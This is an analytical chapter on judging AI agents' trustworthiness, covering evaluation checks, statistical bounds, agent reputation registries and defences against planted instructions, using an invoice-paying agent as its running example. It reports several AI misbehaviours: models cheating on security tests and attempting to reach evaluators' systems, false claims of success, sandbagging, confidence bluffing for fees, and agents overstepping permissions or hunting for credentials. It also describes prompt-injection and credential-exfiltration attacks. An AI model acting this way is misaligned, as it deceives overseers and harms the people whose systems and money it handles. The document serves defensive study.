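Even a well-designed formula depends on the test results that go into it. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, from the AI data company Centific, built a way to check results that a benchmark has already recorded. For each pass, they ask four questions:

1. Does the benchmark's own grading program give the same result when it runs again on the saved output?
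2. Did the agent work out the answer or read it in its materials, or did it type in a figure from nowhere?
3. Does the agent's closing claim match what happened?
4. Does the result stay in the same band (pass, partial or fail) when the agent does the task five times?

Sediqin and colleagues first applied these checks to Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Five models had 84 recorded passes on the tasks the researchers repeated, and 19 (22.6 percent) survived all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, 76 of 180 passes (42.2 percent) survived.

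The standard is strict enough to reject a pass if the grading program can't run offline, but excluding those cases raises the first figure only to 25.7 percent. The result also doesn't depend much on AI judges, because the two checks that use fixed rules account for 77 percent of the rejections on the first benchmark and 87 percent on the second.

The models failed for different reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol produced answers with no traceable work behind them on 49 of 97 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 did so on ten. People who checked all 49 of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases by hand agreed with every verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had more trouble with consistency, passing 24 tasks at least once in five attempts but only 12 of them every time. It also falsely claimed success on 55 of the 97 tasks, which is a good reason to leave an agent's own reports of success out of its trust score.

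The checks have gaps too. Sediqin and colleagues planted unearned answers in clean runs, and the checks caught 36 of 38 when the value simply appeared in the output, but only 2 of 45 when the agent's code had written it. Results from the repetition check also varied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed bands on 25 percent of tasks in one set of runs and on 46 percent in a second set, which used a sample of the same tasks.

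A company could use the method on its own agent, because it has old invoices and knows which payments were correct. It could run the agent five times on each of a few hundred invoices, and count only the invoices the agent gets right every time and for a reason visible in its records.

Agents also cheat on tests. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports on a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each. All five cheated in some runs, for instance by looking up answers online, getting around network restrictions or probing the evaluation software. More capable models didn't cheat more than weaker ones. When researchers asked afterwards, models both admitted what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its counts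 as a lower bound because the monitor may have missed some cheating.

In one case, AISI had mistakenly set up a test that was impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems. A score based only on task completion would have counted this as an ordinary failure and left out the attempt, which was the most important thing the test could have shown about that model.

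### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the company sets these problems aside, counts the invoice agent's failures, and finds none. It can then use a standard calculation to work out what it can conclude from that record.

Let p be the unknown probability that the agent fails on any one trial, and assume that p stays the same and that trials are independent. The probability that one trial goes well is 1 − p, so the probability that n trials in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

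(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n trials with no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence.

Small tests therefore prove very little. An agent that came through nine tasks like AgentAudit's without a failure could still have a failure rate of 28 percent. (The exact formula is better than 3/n for so few trials.)

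To show that the invoice agent fails on fewer than one tool call in 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 calls without a failure. At 20,000 calls a day, the agent makes that many in 15 days. A failure rate of one in 100,000 would still mean a failure every five days on average.

To show that an agent fails less than once in some period, a company has to watch it run without failure for three times that period, however many tasks it handles. Showing less than one failure a year therefore takes three years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 times the period. The Agentic Trust Framework requires eight weeks without a critical incident before the top promotion, but an agent that averages one every 19 days could still meet that requirement.

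All of this assumes the company notices the failures. If the agent pays a thief, the real supplier may not complain until the invoice is a month overdue, and until then the payment counts as a success. A careful company would leave the most recent month or two out of the record.

### When the bound fails

The rule of three applies only when future trials resemble past ones, and an attacker makes sure that they don't. If the agent handles 300,000 ordinary invoices correctly, the company has learned almost nothing about how it handles planted instructions. Suppose two of each day's 2,000 invoices carry such instructions, as in the earlier example. The agent would take 150 days to process 300,000 invoices and would face only 300 attacks. If it resisted all 300, its failure rate under attack could still be 1 percent, and at that rate it would pay a thief every 50 days on average.

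Even the 1 percent figure covers only the attacks the agent happened to receive. An attacker can try different wordings on a copy of the same model until one works, then send it to the agent. The agent's failure rate on that wording might be 90 percent, whatever its average was before. No number of past trials can put an upper limit on the failure rate against such an attacker, because the attacker chooses the next input after learning which ones work.

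A model update also ends the record, because it changes p, and the company has to start counting again from zero. If the provider replaces the model every two months, the longest possible clean record is about 60 days, and the company can never show that its failure rate is below one in 20 days. Keeping the old count on the assumption that newer models are better would be risky. Sediqin and colleagues found that 57 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's passes on Terminal-Bench held up, compared with 47 percent for Opus 5. But on Agents' Last Exam, the newer model's results varied more from run to run.

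Changing the task has a similar effect. An agent whose record comes from matching invoices from 200 familiar suppliers has no record with suppliers in another country, or with contract renewals. Promotion also changes the task, because a Senior agent makes the payments that it only proposed as a Junior. Its accuracy may carry over, but a clerk can no longer stop its mistaken payments.

The trials are also probably not independent. The ten calls for one invoice depend on each other, and fifty weekly invoices that use the same supplier's template are closer to one test than to fifty. If the agent keeps notes, one mistaken note can affect every later invoice from that supplier. The effective number of trials is therefore smaller than the count in the log, and the true bound is weaker than 3/n.

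### When a model suspects a test

Statistics can't help if a model behaves differently during tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it, which may not change what the model does. Anthropic tried to measure how often it does in Claude Mythos 5.2. It used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity and had a second model judge how far suspicion shaped Mythos 5.2's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results. The judge connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without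 that estimate, nobody can tell how to adjust a test score.

Models can behave worse in a test than in real use, even when they suspect they are being tested. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found one such case in a study that OpenAI published in November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they compared a test of whether coding agents respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records of real use. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote about being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, and in only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

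Success depended on the purpose a model inferred for the test. A model succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when it inferred that the aim was to resist malicious instructions. In the second case, it presumably treated the warning as an attack and ignored it. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the match between test cases and real ones is approximate and that six models is a small sample.

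If that explanation is right, no fixed correction will work. The invoice agent might look too safe in an injection test because it recognises the trap. It might look too careless in a test of whether it heeds fraud warnings because it mistakes the warning for a trap. To adjust the scores correctly, the company would need to know what the agent guessed in each test.

More realistic tests help only for a while. Infobae reports OpenAI's finding that each generation of models is better at spotting tests, so a setting that seemed real to one model may look artificial to the next. A model can recognise even a replay of real conversations as a test if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. Training may partly explain why models are getting better at spotting tests. OpenAI found that o3 and later models reasoned more about how their work was graded or overseen as capability training continued.

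According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says in its 2026 Risk Report that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe, and could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have noticed a test. So if models wrote less often that they suspected a test, it could mean either that the tests had become more realistic or that the models had stopped mentioning their suspicions.

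### What a rough score is good for

Defenders of scoring can accept most of this criticism. A company with 40 agents and two security reviewers has to decide which agent to look at first, and a rough score is better than an arbitrary order. People already make sensible use of credit scores and restaurant inspections, which are also imperfect.

There is some evidence that a test can measure how safely an agent behaves in real use if it resembles the deployment closely enough. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after incidents with it, and turned the failures into new tests. The company found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. But OpenAI also changed the model's training and added monitoring, so it is hard to know how much the tests themselves contributed.

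Test scores can rank agents in the wrong order if the gap between test and real-use performance varies from model to model. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, this gap differed between models by up to 27 points, enough for two models to swap places. AgentAudit's scores probably separate an agent at 95 from one at 23, but they are poor grounds for choosing between agents at 95 and 81, particularly when the agent at 95 supplied the judge.

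Scores are better used to trigger reviews than to grant permissions, because mistakes do less harm. If a score drops for no good reason, a reviewer loses half an hour. If a wrongly high score lets an agent pay suppliers unattended, the company can lose the money. A bad result is also more informative than a good one. One payment to a thief proves that the agent can be fooled, while 300 refusals show only that those 300 attempts didn't work. It therefore makes sense to remove permissions automatically when a score is low, but to require other evidence before adding any when it is high.

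For the same reason, the company should keep the component scores rather than rely on the average. It can set a minimum for each one, as in NIST's criteria-based algorithm, including a separate minimum for resistance to planted instructions. It can also hide harmless test instructions in live invoices, where the agent is less likely to recognize a test. If the agent ignores all 300 of 300 such instructions, the company can estimate its failure rate on that kind of instruction at 1 percent or less, until the next model update. Scores from other companies can't replace these tests, because those companies gave the agent different work.

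The company can then use the clean record to set a spending limit. After eight weeks without an incident, the invoice agent could still be failing once every 19 days, or about 20 times a year. If each failure costs one payment and the limit is $5,000, losses could be almost $100,000 a year, not counting those caused by an attacker who has found wording that manipulates the agent. A finance director can judge whether that amount is acceptable more easily than whether a trust score of 89.8 is.

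## Judging unfamiliar agents by reputation

A company usually can't test another company's agent the way it can test its own. Suppose a new supplier sends an invoice, and the company's invoice agent needs to know whether the bank account on it belongs to that supplier. Another company's agent, which nobody in the accounts department has heard of, sells account checks. A cryptographic identity can establish that this is the agent other customers used, but not that its answers were right. Without test results, the invoice agent has to rely on those customers' ratings.

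Online marketplaces collect and police reviews, but agents from different companies often have no marketplace in common. ERC-8004 is a draft standard for sharing ratings without a shared marketplace. According to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025.

### Three public registries

ERC-8004 keeps its records on blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger with identical copies on many computers, so no single company can alter or delete an entry. Anyone can open an account on it, called an address, without giving a name. Writing an entry costs a small fee called gas.

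The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, which belongs to the agent's owner. The token links to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses of its services.

The reputation registry stores ratings, each of which is a number with up to two tags for what it measures and an optional link to evidence, such as a payment receipt. The registry rejects ratings from an agent's own owner and operators but accepts them from any other address. It has no official score. To get a score, a program chooses which reviewers and tags to include, and the registry returns the average.

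The validation registry is for checking particular pieces of work. A validator might repeat the job, putting down a deposit that it loses if it lies, or examine attestation evidence from the agent's hardware. It then scores the work from 0 to 100. This would help the invoice agent most, but Singh reports that the project withdrew the registry for rework, and the official deployment doesn't include it.

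### What the registries contain

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains, from the launch in early 2026 to May 13. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
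| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 percent had no registration file. Even a listed service may not work. The monitoring site ASPERN reports that it contacted 2,088 agent hosts on November 30, 2026, and got a successful response from 279.

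To find fake reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced the account that first funded each reviewer's address. If several reviewers shared a funding source, they flagged the group as a likely Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. This method can wrongly flag innocent people, such as customers of a platform that funds its users' accounts. But the largest groups also behaved like software, working through long lists of agents and giving the same scores with the same tags. On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged reviewers had written 96 percent of the ratings.

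Among agents that also had other ratings, removing those flagged as fake lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the flagged activity may therefore be automated filler rather than promotion.

The registries have grown since May. At the start of December, ASPERN counted about 2.36 million registrations. If its figures are right, ten addresses wrote 34 percent of all ratings, and 92 percent of rated agents have only one reviewer.

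### Buying a better score

Suppose the account checker has three ratings of 80, and the invoice agent hires only agents that average at least 90. If no rating can exceed 100, the owner can calculate how many perfect ratings to add:

k = n × (τ − m) / (100 − τ), rounded up

An agent with three ratings averaging 80 out of 100 needs three perfect ratings to raise its average to 90, since 3 × (90 − 80) / (100 − 90) = 3. The agent's owner can't rate it from their own address, but can open a new one and submit the ratings from there. On Base, three ratings cost about $0.0081. On each of the three chains, at least 68 percent of the agents rated on a 100-point scale needed five or fewer perfect ratings to reach an average of 90.

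The registry doesn't cap ratings at 100, so a single rating of 120 would be enough. A competitor could submit −240 and bring the average down to zero. A long record doesn't protect an agent either. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to about zero.

An earlier draft of the standard, on Ethereum's website, limited scores to a range of 0 to 100 and required the agent to give each reviewer signed permission. The deployed version dropped both rules. According to the draft, Sybil attacks could still inflate the reputation of fake agents.

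Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions that a usable score must meet, and the registry fails them all:

1. **The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.** Developers make up their own tags. Under the tag "review" on Ethereum, some people rate out of 5 and others out of 100. A delighted customer who gave the account checker 5 out of 5 would lower its average from 80 to 61.
2. **A few dishonest ratings can't move the score far.** The registry limits neither the influence of one rating nor the number from one reviewer. One address on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.
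3. **Each rating reflects a real job.** At least 98.7 percent of ratings on every chain had neither a payment receipt nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2 percent of reviewers had any record of the type of payment that agents usually make.
4. **Faking a score costs more than it can earn.** The median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments, which is 259 times the cost of a rating.

Seventy cents is a small amount to steal, and Xiong and colleagues don't show that any buyer lost money because of a fake rating. But the fee for a rating doesn't depend on how much money the agent handles, so it won't rise when agents start to handle larger sums.

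Singh, writing on the site of the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy, replies that the standard offers a shared public record, not a guarantee that reputations can't be faked. Buyers are supposed to count only ratings from known customers or ratings with receipts. Few ratings currently qualify. At most 0.6 percent of ratings on Base had a receipt, or roughly 740 ratings for 28,592 rated agents. Even if buyers insisted on receipts, an owner could pay its own agent from a second address and lose only the fee.

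Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, verified payments, a limit on the influence of each funding source, and a median in place of the average. The median alone would do little when an agent has few ratings. Three fake ratings of 100 would raise the account checker's median to 90 as well. An attacker targeting the agent with 1,552 ratings would need about as many fakes, which would cost around $4 in total on Base.

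### Following the money

Another approach is to ignore ratings and look at which agents other customers pay. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) take this approach at Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC. They use payments made through x402, a protocol in which a website answers a request with a price and the agent replies with a signed payment. Their dataset covers 157 days, 16 blockchains and 66 million payments from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

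Suppose the invoice agent has paid a translation agent $4 in all. Company A has paid that translator $8 and the account checker $8. Company B has paid each of them $1. Anduin treats these payments as a network of pipes from the invoice agent through the translator and the two companies to the account checker. The amount paid sets each pipe's width. The three algorithms differ in how they use the invoice agent's own $4:

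- Maximum flow makes both companies share the $4, so the account checker scores 4.
- Summation gives each company its own copy of the $4. Company A contributes 4 and Company B contributes 1, for a score of 5.
- Amplified flow pools the two copies into $8, and Company A's pipes are wide enough to use it all, so the score is 8.

An attacker can invent a thousand companies, have them pay its own account checker, and still keep the money, because it only moves between the attacker's own addresses. But the fake companies count only if they also pay the translator, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that, under all three algorithms, a fraudulent agent's score can't exceed what the attacker has spent this way.

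They then ranked candidate providers for each of 813 buyers to predict which new provider the buyer would pay next, and calculated what it would cost to put a fake provider at the top of every list. Amplified flow put the right provider first for 22.8 percent of buyers, from lists that averaged 381 candidates. Collaborative filtering, which counts how many similar customers use a provider, did about as well at 23.2 percent. But faking first place on every list would cost $358 under collaborative filtering and $8,259 under amplified flow, which is 20 percent of everything those buyers had spent.

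A thief may need only one victim, though. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and taking first place on its list would cost the thief $291, or 2.3 percent of that. The thief would also receive the services it paid for.

The test also measured what buyers chose, which may differ from what served them well. In about half of all buyer-provider pairs, the buyer had paid only once, and some of those buyers may have been disappointed. The security proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already pays. An attacker could break this assumption by first selling the invoice agent a good, cheap translation.

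### Limiting the loss

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money is at risk when a buyer trusts the wrong agent. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust, in money, to agents it has dealt with. A payment goes through only if a chain of these links, or several chains together, can cover it. The system reserves that capacity until the buyer gives feedback. Good feedback releases it and adds a direct link worth the amount of the payment, while bad feedback destroys it.

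Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to a thief. The thief can create any number of fake agents and give them unlimited trust in one another, but any payment from an honest agent to the thief or its fakes has to cross one of those two links, so at most $20 is at risk at any moment. In simulations with 10,000 fake identities, systems that counted ratings or sales let 10,000 times as much money reach the attacker as with one fake identity, while AgentValve's limit didn't change.

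Approving a simple payment on Ethereum costs between 4 and 21 cents, which is too much for a two-cent account check. Many payments would also fail for lack of trust. In a network that Zhang and colleagues built from real Ethereum transactions, existing links couldn't support 44 percent of sampled payments under any settings, and the loosest settings they tested approved only half.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limit applies at any one moment and doesn't cap total losses. If a buyer gives no feedback before the deadline, the system releases the capacity as though nothing had gone wrong. With a one-week deadline and victims who notice after 30 days, a thief could take $20 five times, for a total of $100.

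For the invoice agent, the larger gap is that AgentValve counts only payments made through it. If the account checker lies about who owns the Portuguese account, the company loses the two-cent fee and also sends $4,800 to a thief through its bank, a payment AgentValve does not count.

### What a record leaves out

A new agent has no record for any of these systems to use. Anduin can't rate a provider until a customer connected to the buyer has paid it, and a buyer with no payment history gets no ratings. AgentValve lets a newcomer buy trust with a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of trust, so a thief who pays $50 to steal $50 gains nothing at first, but an honest newcomer pays the same fee. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) lists other options, including deposits, restricted first jobs and demonstration tasks, but says that nobody yet knows the right balance.

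An agent can behave honestly for a long time and then cheat once on something valuable. If the account checker earns 1,000 ratings of 100 and then a zero, its average is still 99.9. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) describes Cairn, a ratings platform that gives recent ratings more weight and scores agents more cautiously when they have few ratings. That would shorten the time a cheating agent could benefit from its old ratings, but its score can fall only after it has cheated. In AgentValve, a good record also increases the possible loss. If one customer has paid a provider $5 a thousand times and given good feedback each time, the provider has built up a direct link of $5,000, which it could take in a single payment.

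The agent behind the record can also change. ERC-8004 tokens are transferable, so an owner can sell an agent's identity. The registry then clears the payment address but keeps the ratings. Singh advises buyers to check for changes of ownership, but many transfers are routine, since some platforms register agents for their customers and then hand them over. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 tokens. A model update is even harder to notice, because the token doesn't change owners and ratings don't have to record which model the agent was using.

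An agent's good record may also come from a different kind of work than the job requires. Chishti and colleagues imagine choosing an agent to audit the security of a financial program that handles $10 million. One candidate has completed 500 debugging tasks, with a 92 percent success rate according to automated tests. The other has completed only 50 debugging tasks but also 30 security audits, with an 85 percent success rate according to expert reviewers. A single score would probably rank the first candidate higher. Chishti and colleagues propose a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work, with more weight for stricter checks, which would rank the second higher.

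The proposal presents a design but no experiment. Separate cards would also divide ratings that are already scarce. Rated agents on Base had an average of 4.3 ratings each, so splitting those ratings among four kinds of work would leave about one per card.

### Asking the agent itself

If the ratings don't help, the invoice agent could ask the account checker how confident it is. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tested whether a language model answers that question honestly when its fee depends on the answer. In the game, the agent reports high or low confidence, and a simulated user decides whether to give it the task. The agent earns a fee whenever it gets the task, even if it fails. The user sees the result only after delegating, and uses it to decide how far to trust the agent in the next round.

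Arghal and colleagues gave the model its true chance of success, so any false report had to come from the incentives rather than an inaccurate estimate of its ability. The model reported high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail. It almost never understated its chances, reporting high confidence on 98 percent of the tasks it would probably complete.

Reputation restrains bluffing less than one might expect. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is never an equilibrium in the two-round version of the game. If the user believed that every agent was honest, a failure after a confident report would look like bad luck, so bluffing would carry no penalty. In the experiment, the model bluffed more often when the user thought it was more honest and capable. It also underestimated how readily the user would delegate, so a model that predicted this more accurately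 might bluff more.

The same thing happened with real multiple-choice maths questions, where the model had to judge its own chances. It was overconfident by an average of 9.6 percentage points when asked directly and 19.2 in the game. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right, as the gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9.

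Arghal and colleagues estimate that the bluffing destroyed 68 percent of what the user could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the model bluffed could recover less than a third of that loss, because reports that are high for most tasks, easy or hard, contain little information. These figures come from one model and a simulated user, so they could be quite different for another agent.

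The invoice agent could learn more about the checker by asking about accounts whose owners the company already knows. For $6, it could hide 300 of these among its real queries. If the checker answered all 300 correctly, the rule of three would put its error rate on such accounts at about 1 percent or less. But a checker working with the thief could answer all 300 correctly and lie only about the thief's account, so the company would still need a separate check before sending $4,800 to a new supplier.

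## Deciding whether to allow an action

The policy decision point is the last place to stop a bad payment before the money moves. When the invoice agent asks to send $4,800 to a new supplier, the decision point can approve the request, refuse it or pass it to a person. Its rules work well for questions with a definite answer, such as whether the amount is under the limit. It is much harder to tell whether the payment is part of the job the clerk assigned, because a payment request doesn't normally contain that information.

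### Permission to use a tool

In OpenAI's example of the lapsing document-signing subscription, the vendor, the amount and the payment tool are all within the rules. A decision point that checks only those facts will approve the renewal, even though nobody decided to sign another year's contract. OpenAI therefore advises companies to grant authority for each task (task-scoped authorisation) rather than treat a connection to a tool as permission for everything the tool can do.

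For the invoice agent, the task token could refer to a list of the day's approved invoices, and the payment system could refuse any payment that isn't on the list. The renewal isn't on it, so it would go to a person. The rule works because the company has turned "pay the approved invoices" into a list that a computer can check. It would fail if the agent also decided which invoices to approve. The vendor could email an invoice for the renewal, and the agent could match it to last year's order and approve it, which would put the payment on the list.

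Many tasks don't come with a list of allowed actions. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an incident from August 2026, in which an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. No attacker was involved. The assistant did what its user had asked, but in a way the user hadn't approved, which the Australian Signals Directorate calls specification gaming. The gym's software was the last check on the assistant's actions, and it evidently let one customer's assistant change another customer's place on the waiting list.

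Coding agents make similar mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. One user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's. Another agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials. Both agents were trying to help and were using tools they were allowed to use.

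### Why filters miss hostile instructions

Neither filtering out text that an outsider planted nor training the model to ignore it is a reliable defence, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the AI company Perplexity's response to NIST. Developers label each piece of a model's input by its source and train the model to give the operator's instructions priority over a stranger's. But the model has only learned this priority, and nothing in its design enforces it. Newer models follow it better, though a text's tone and structure often still influence them more than its label does.

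When attacks are rare, most of a separate filter's alarms can be false. Suppose a filter catches 95 percent of planted instructions and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean invoices. If two of the day's 2,000 invoices contain planted instructions, the filter will raise about 22 alarms a day, of which 20 are false, and still miss about one attack every ten days. Discarding everything it flags would leave about 20 clean invoices unpaid each day.

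The wording may not help either. A supplier that has changed banks writes the same sentence as a thief posing as that supplier, so a filter that reads only the sentence can't tell them apart, however good it is at language.

Models have become much harder to fool. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that in a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt between them, the success rate rose to 5 or 6 percent.

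Newer models did better in a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs and describes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Each model faced 72 attack scenarios ten times, and none of these 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 when a second layer of automated checks was on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8 percent of attempts succeeded with OpenAI's automated reviewer on and 19 percent with it off, though OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

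The tests found no failures in 72 scenarios, but by the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about 4 percent. The calculation counts scenarios rather than runs because ten repeats of one scenario are not independent trials. The result is also weaker because the attacks were tuned on an older Claude model, and a determined thief would tune them on the current one.

Some attacks look harmless even to a careful reader. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, instructions that looked like a colleague's routine request. One step, listed among ordinary ones, sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed it in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences compare an action with what the user wants, and here the user had supplied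 the instruction. It says a human contractor would have done the same. Only limits on the files and network addresses the agent could reach would have stopped the attack.

After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on the company's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Staff then added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

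### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, doesn't try to recognise hostile text. It limits what outside text can affect. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design, and for the invoice agent it would work like this:

1. A planning model receives the clerk's request and no outside material. It writes a short program: open each approved invoice, extract the details, look up the supplier, schedule the payment.
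2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a detail from an email, the interpreter gives the email to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an amount.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their tags.
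5. Before each sensitive tool call, a fixed rule checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

The thief's white text now reaches only the quarantined model. It can change the value the model returns, but it can't add a step to the program, because the planning model finished the program before anything opened the email. The white text has no effect if the program takes the account number from the supplier database. If the number comes from the email, it is tagged as untrusted and the payment rule blocks the call.

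Nikolaou and colleagues write such a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

AG (send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path the program could take". The rest means that if the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source.

Tags can also protect secrets. *SPA* (2026), which describes a related system, distinguishes two kinds of label. Integrity labels keep unreliable data from influencing sensitive actions, and confidentiality labels keep private data away from people who shouldn't have it. A rule based on confidentiality labels could stop the invoice agent from emailing one supplier's prices to another.

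### Tasks left undone

If applied strictly, the rule above would stop the invoice agent from paying anyone, because the amount on an invoice always comes from the supplier. The company would have to take the amount from its own purchase order and use the invoice only for comparison. Many other useful jobs also require an agent to act on facts that outsiders supply.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured the downside of enforcing data-flow rules on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that attacks agents while they do office work. They ran CaMeL on 16 tasks, three times each, with its data-flow rules off and then on. They also tested their own system, Randori, whose rules are always on. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, ran a similar comparison on 21 workplace-chat tasks with a system that Garby and colleagues call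 TypeGuard.

| System and tasks | Completed with rules off | Completed with rules on |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2, banking | 67% | 38% |
| CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5, banking | 71% | 38% |
| TypeGuard, workplace chat | 71% | 38% |
| Randori with GPT-5.2, banking | Not tested | 75% |
| Randori with MiMo-v2.5, banking | Not tested | 65% |

With its rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only about half as many tasks. The tests were small, so the margin of error on CaMeL's 38 percent is about 27 percentage points either way.

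*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, calls its cost "comparatively modest" and expects it to fall as models get better at planning. That may be right for the design without the rules. But with the rules on, each of the two models Garby and colleagues tested completed 18 of 48 runs. Nikolaou and colleagues used a third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL completed 6 of the 16 banking tasks, the same proportion. The rules seem to be the limit here, since even a better planner can't finish a task if the rules forbid the only way to do it.

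Endorsement lets Randori complete many of these tasks. The planning model can mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted, but only in the program it writes before it reads any outside data. If the clerk asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the program can endorse the payee and amount in that file. Without endorsement, Randori's completion rate fell from 65 to 54 percent with the model MiMo-v2.5 and from 75 to 62.5 percent with the model Qwen3.7-plus.

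For programs that contain no endorsements, Garby and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that even a fully compromised planning model can't get around the rules, as long as the company labels its data sources correctly and puts a check on every sensitive tool. CaMeL has no such proof, and Garby and colleagues found ways for secrets to leak past its tracking. For example, the tracking doesn't cover the code that retries a failed plan, so secrets can leak through it.

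To avoid losing tasks when a rule blocks a call, the system in *APPA* (2026) looks for another route that the policy allows, such as doing part of the work in an isolated branch. It completed 64 to 91 percent of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 guarded runs. The tasks were different from AgentDojo's, so the figures don't show that APPA would beat Randori.

Restrictions also accumulate over a long job, which researchers call label creep. Once an agent with a memory has read one untrusted email, everything it produces afterwards may carry the email's tag. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of tasks, each with 4 to 20 tool calls, to see whether a better arrangement of agents could prevent this. Giving the agents more direct links and keeping sensitive tools with a few of them helped, but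 no arrangement stopped the spread. Direct links also make monitoring harder, because five fully connected agents have 10 links to watch and 20 have 190.

The simulation used no language model, and it counted calls made under restriction rather than failed tasks. The invoice agent could avoid much of the problem by starting a fresh session for each invoice, so that an email's tag affected ten calls instead of the day's 20,000. This fails if the agent keeps notes on its suppliers, because the notes carry the tags into the next session.

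### Judgement calls and harmful combinations

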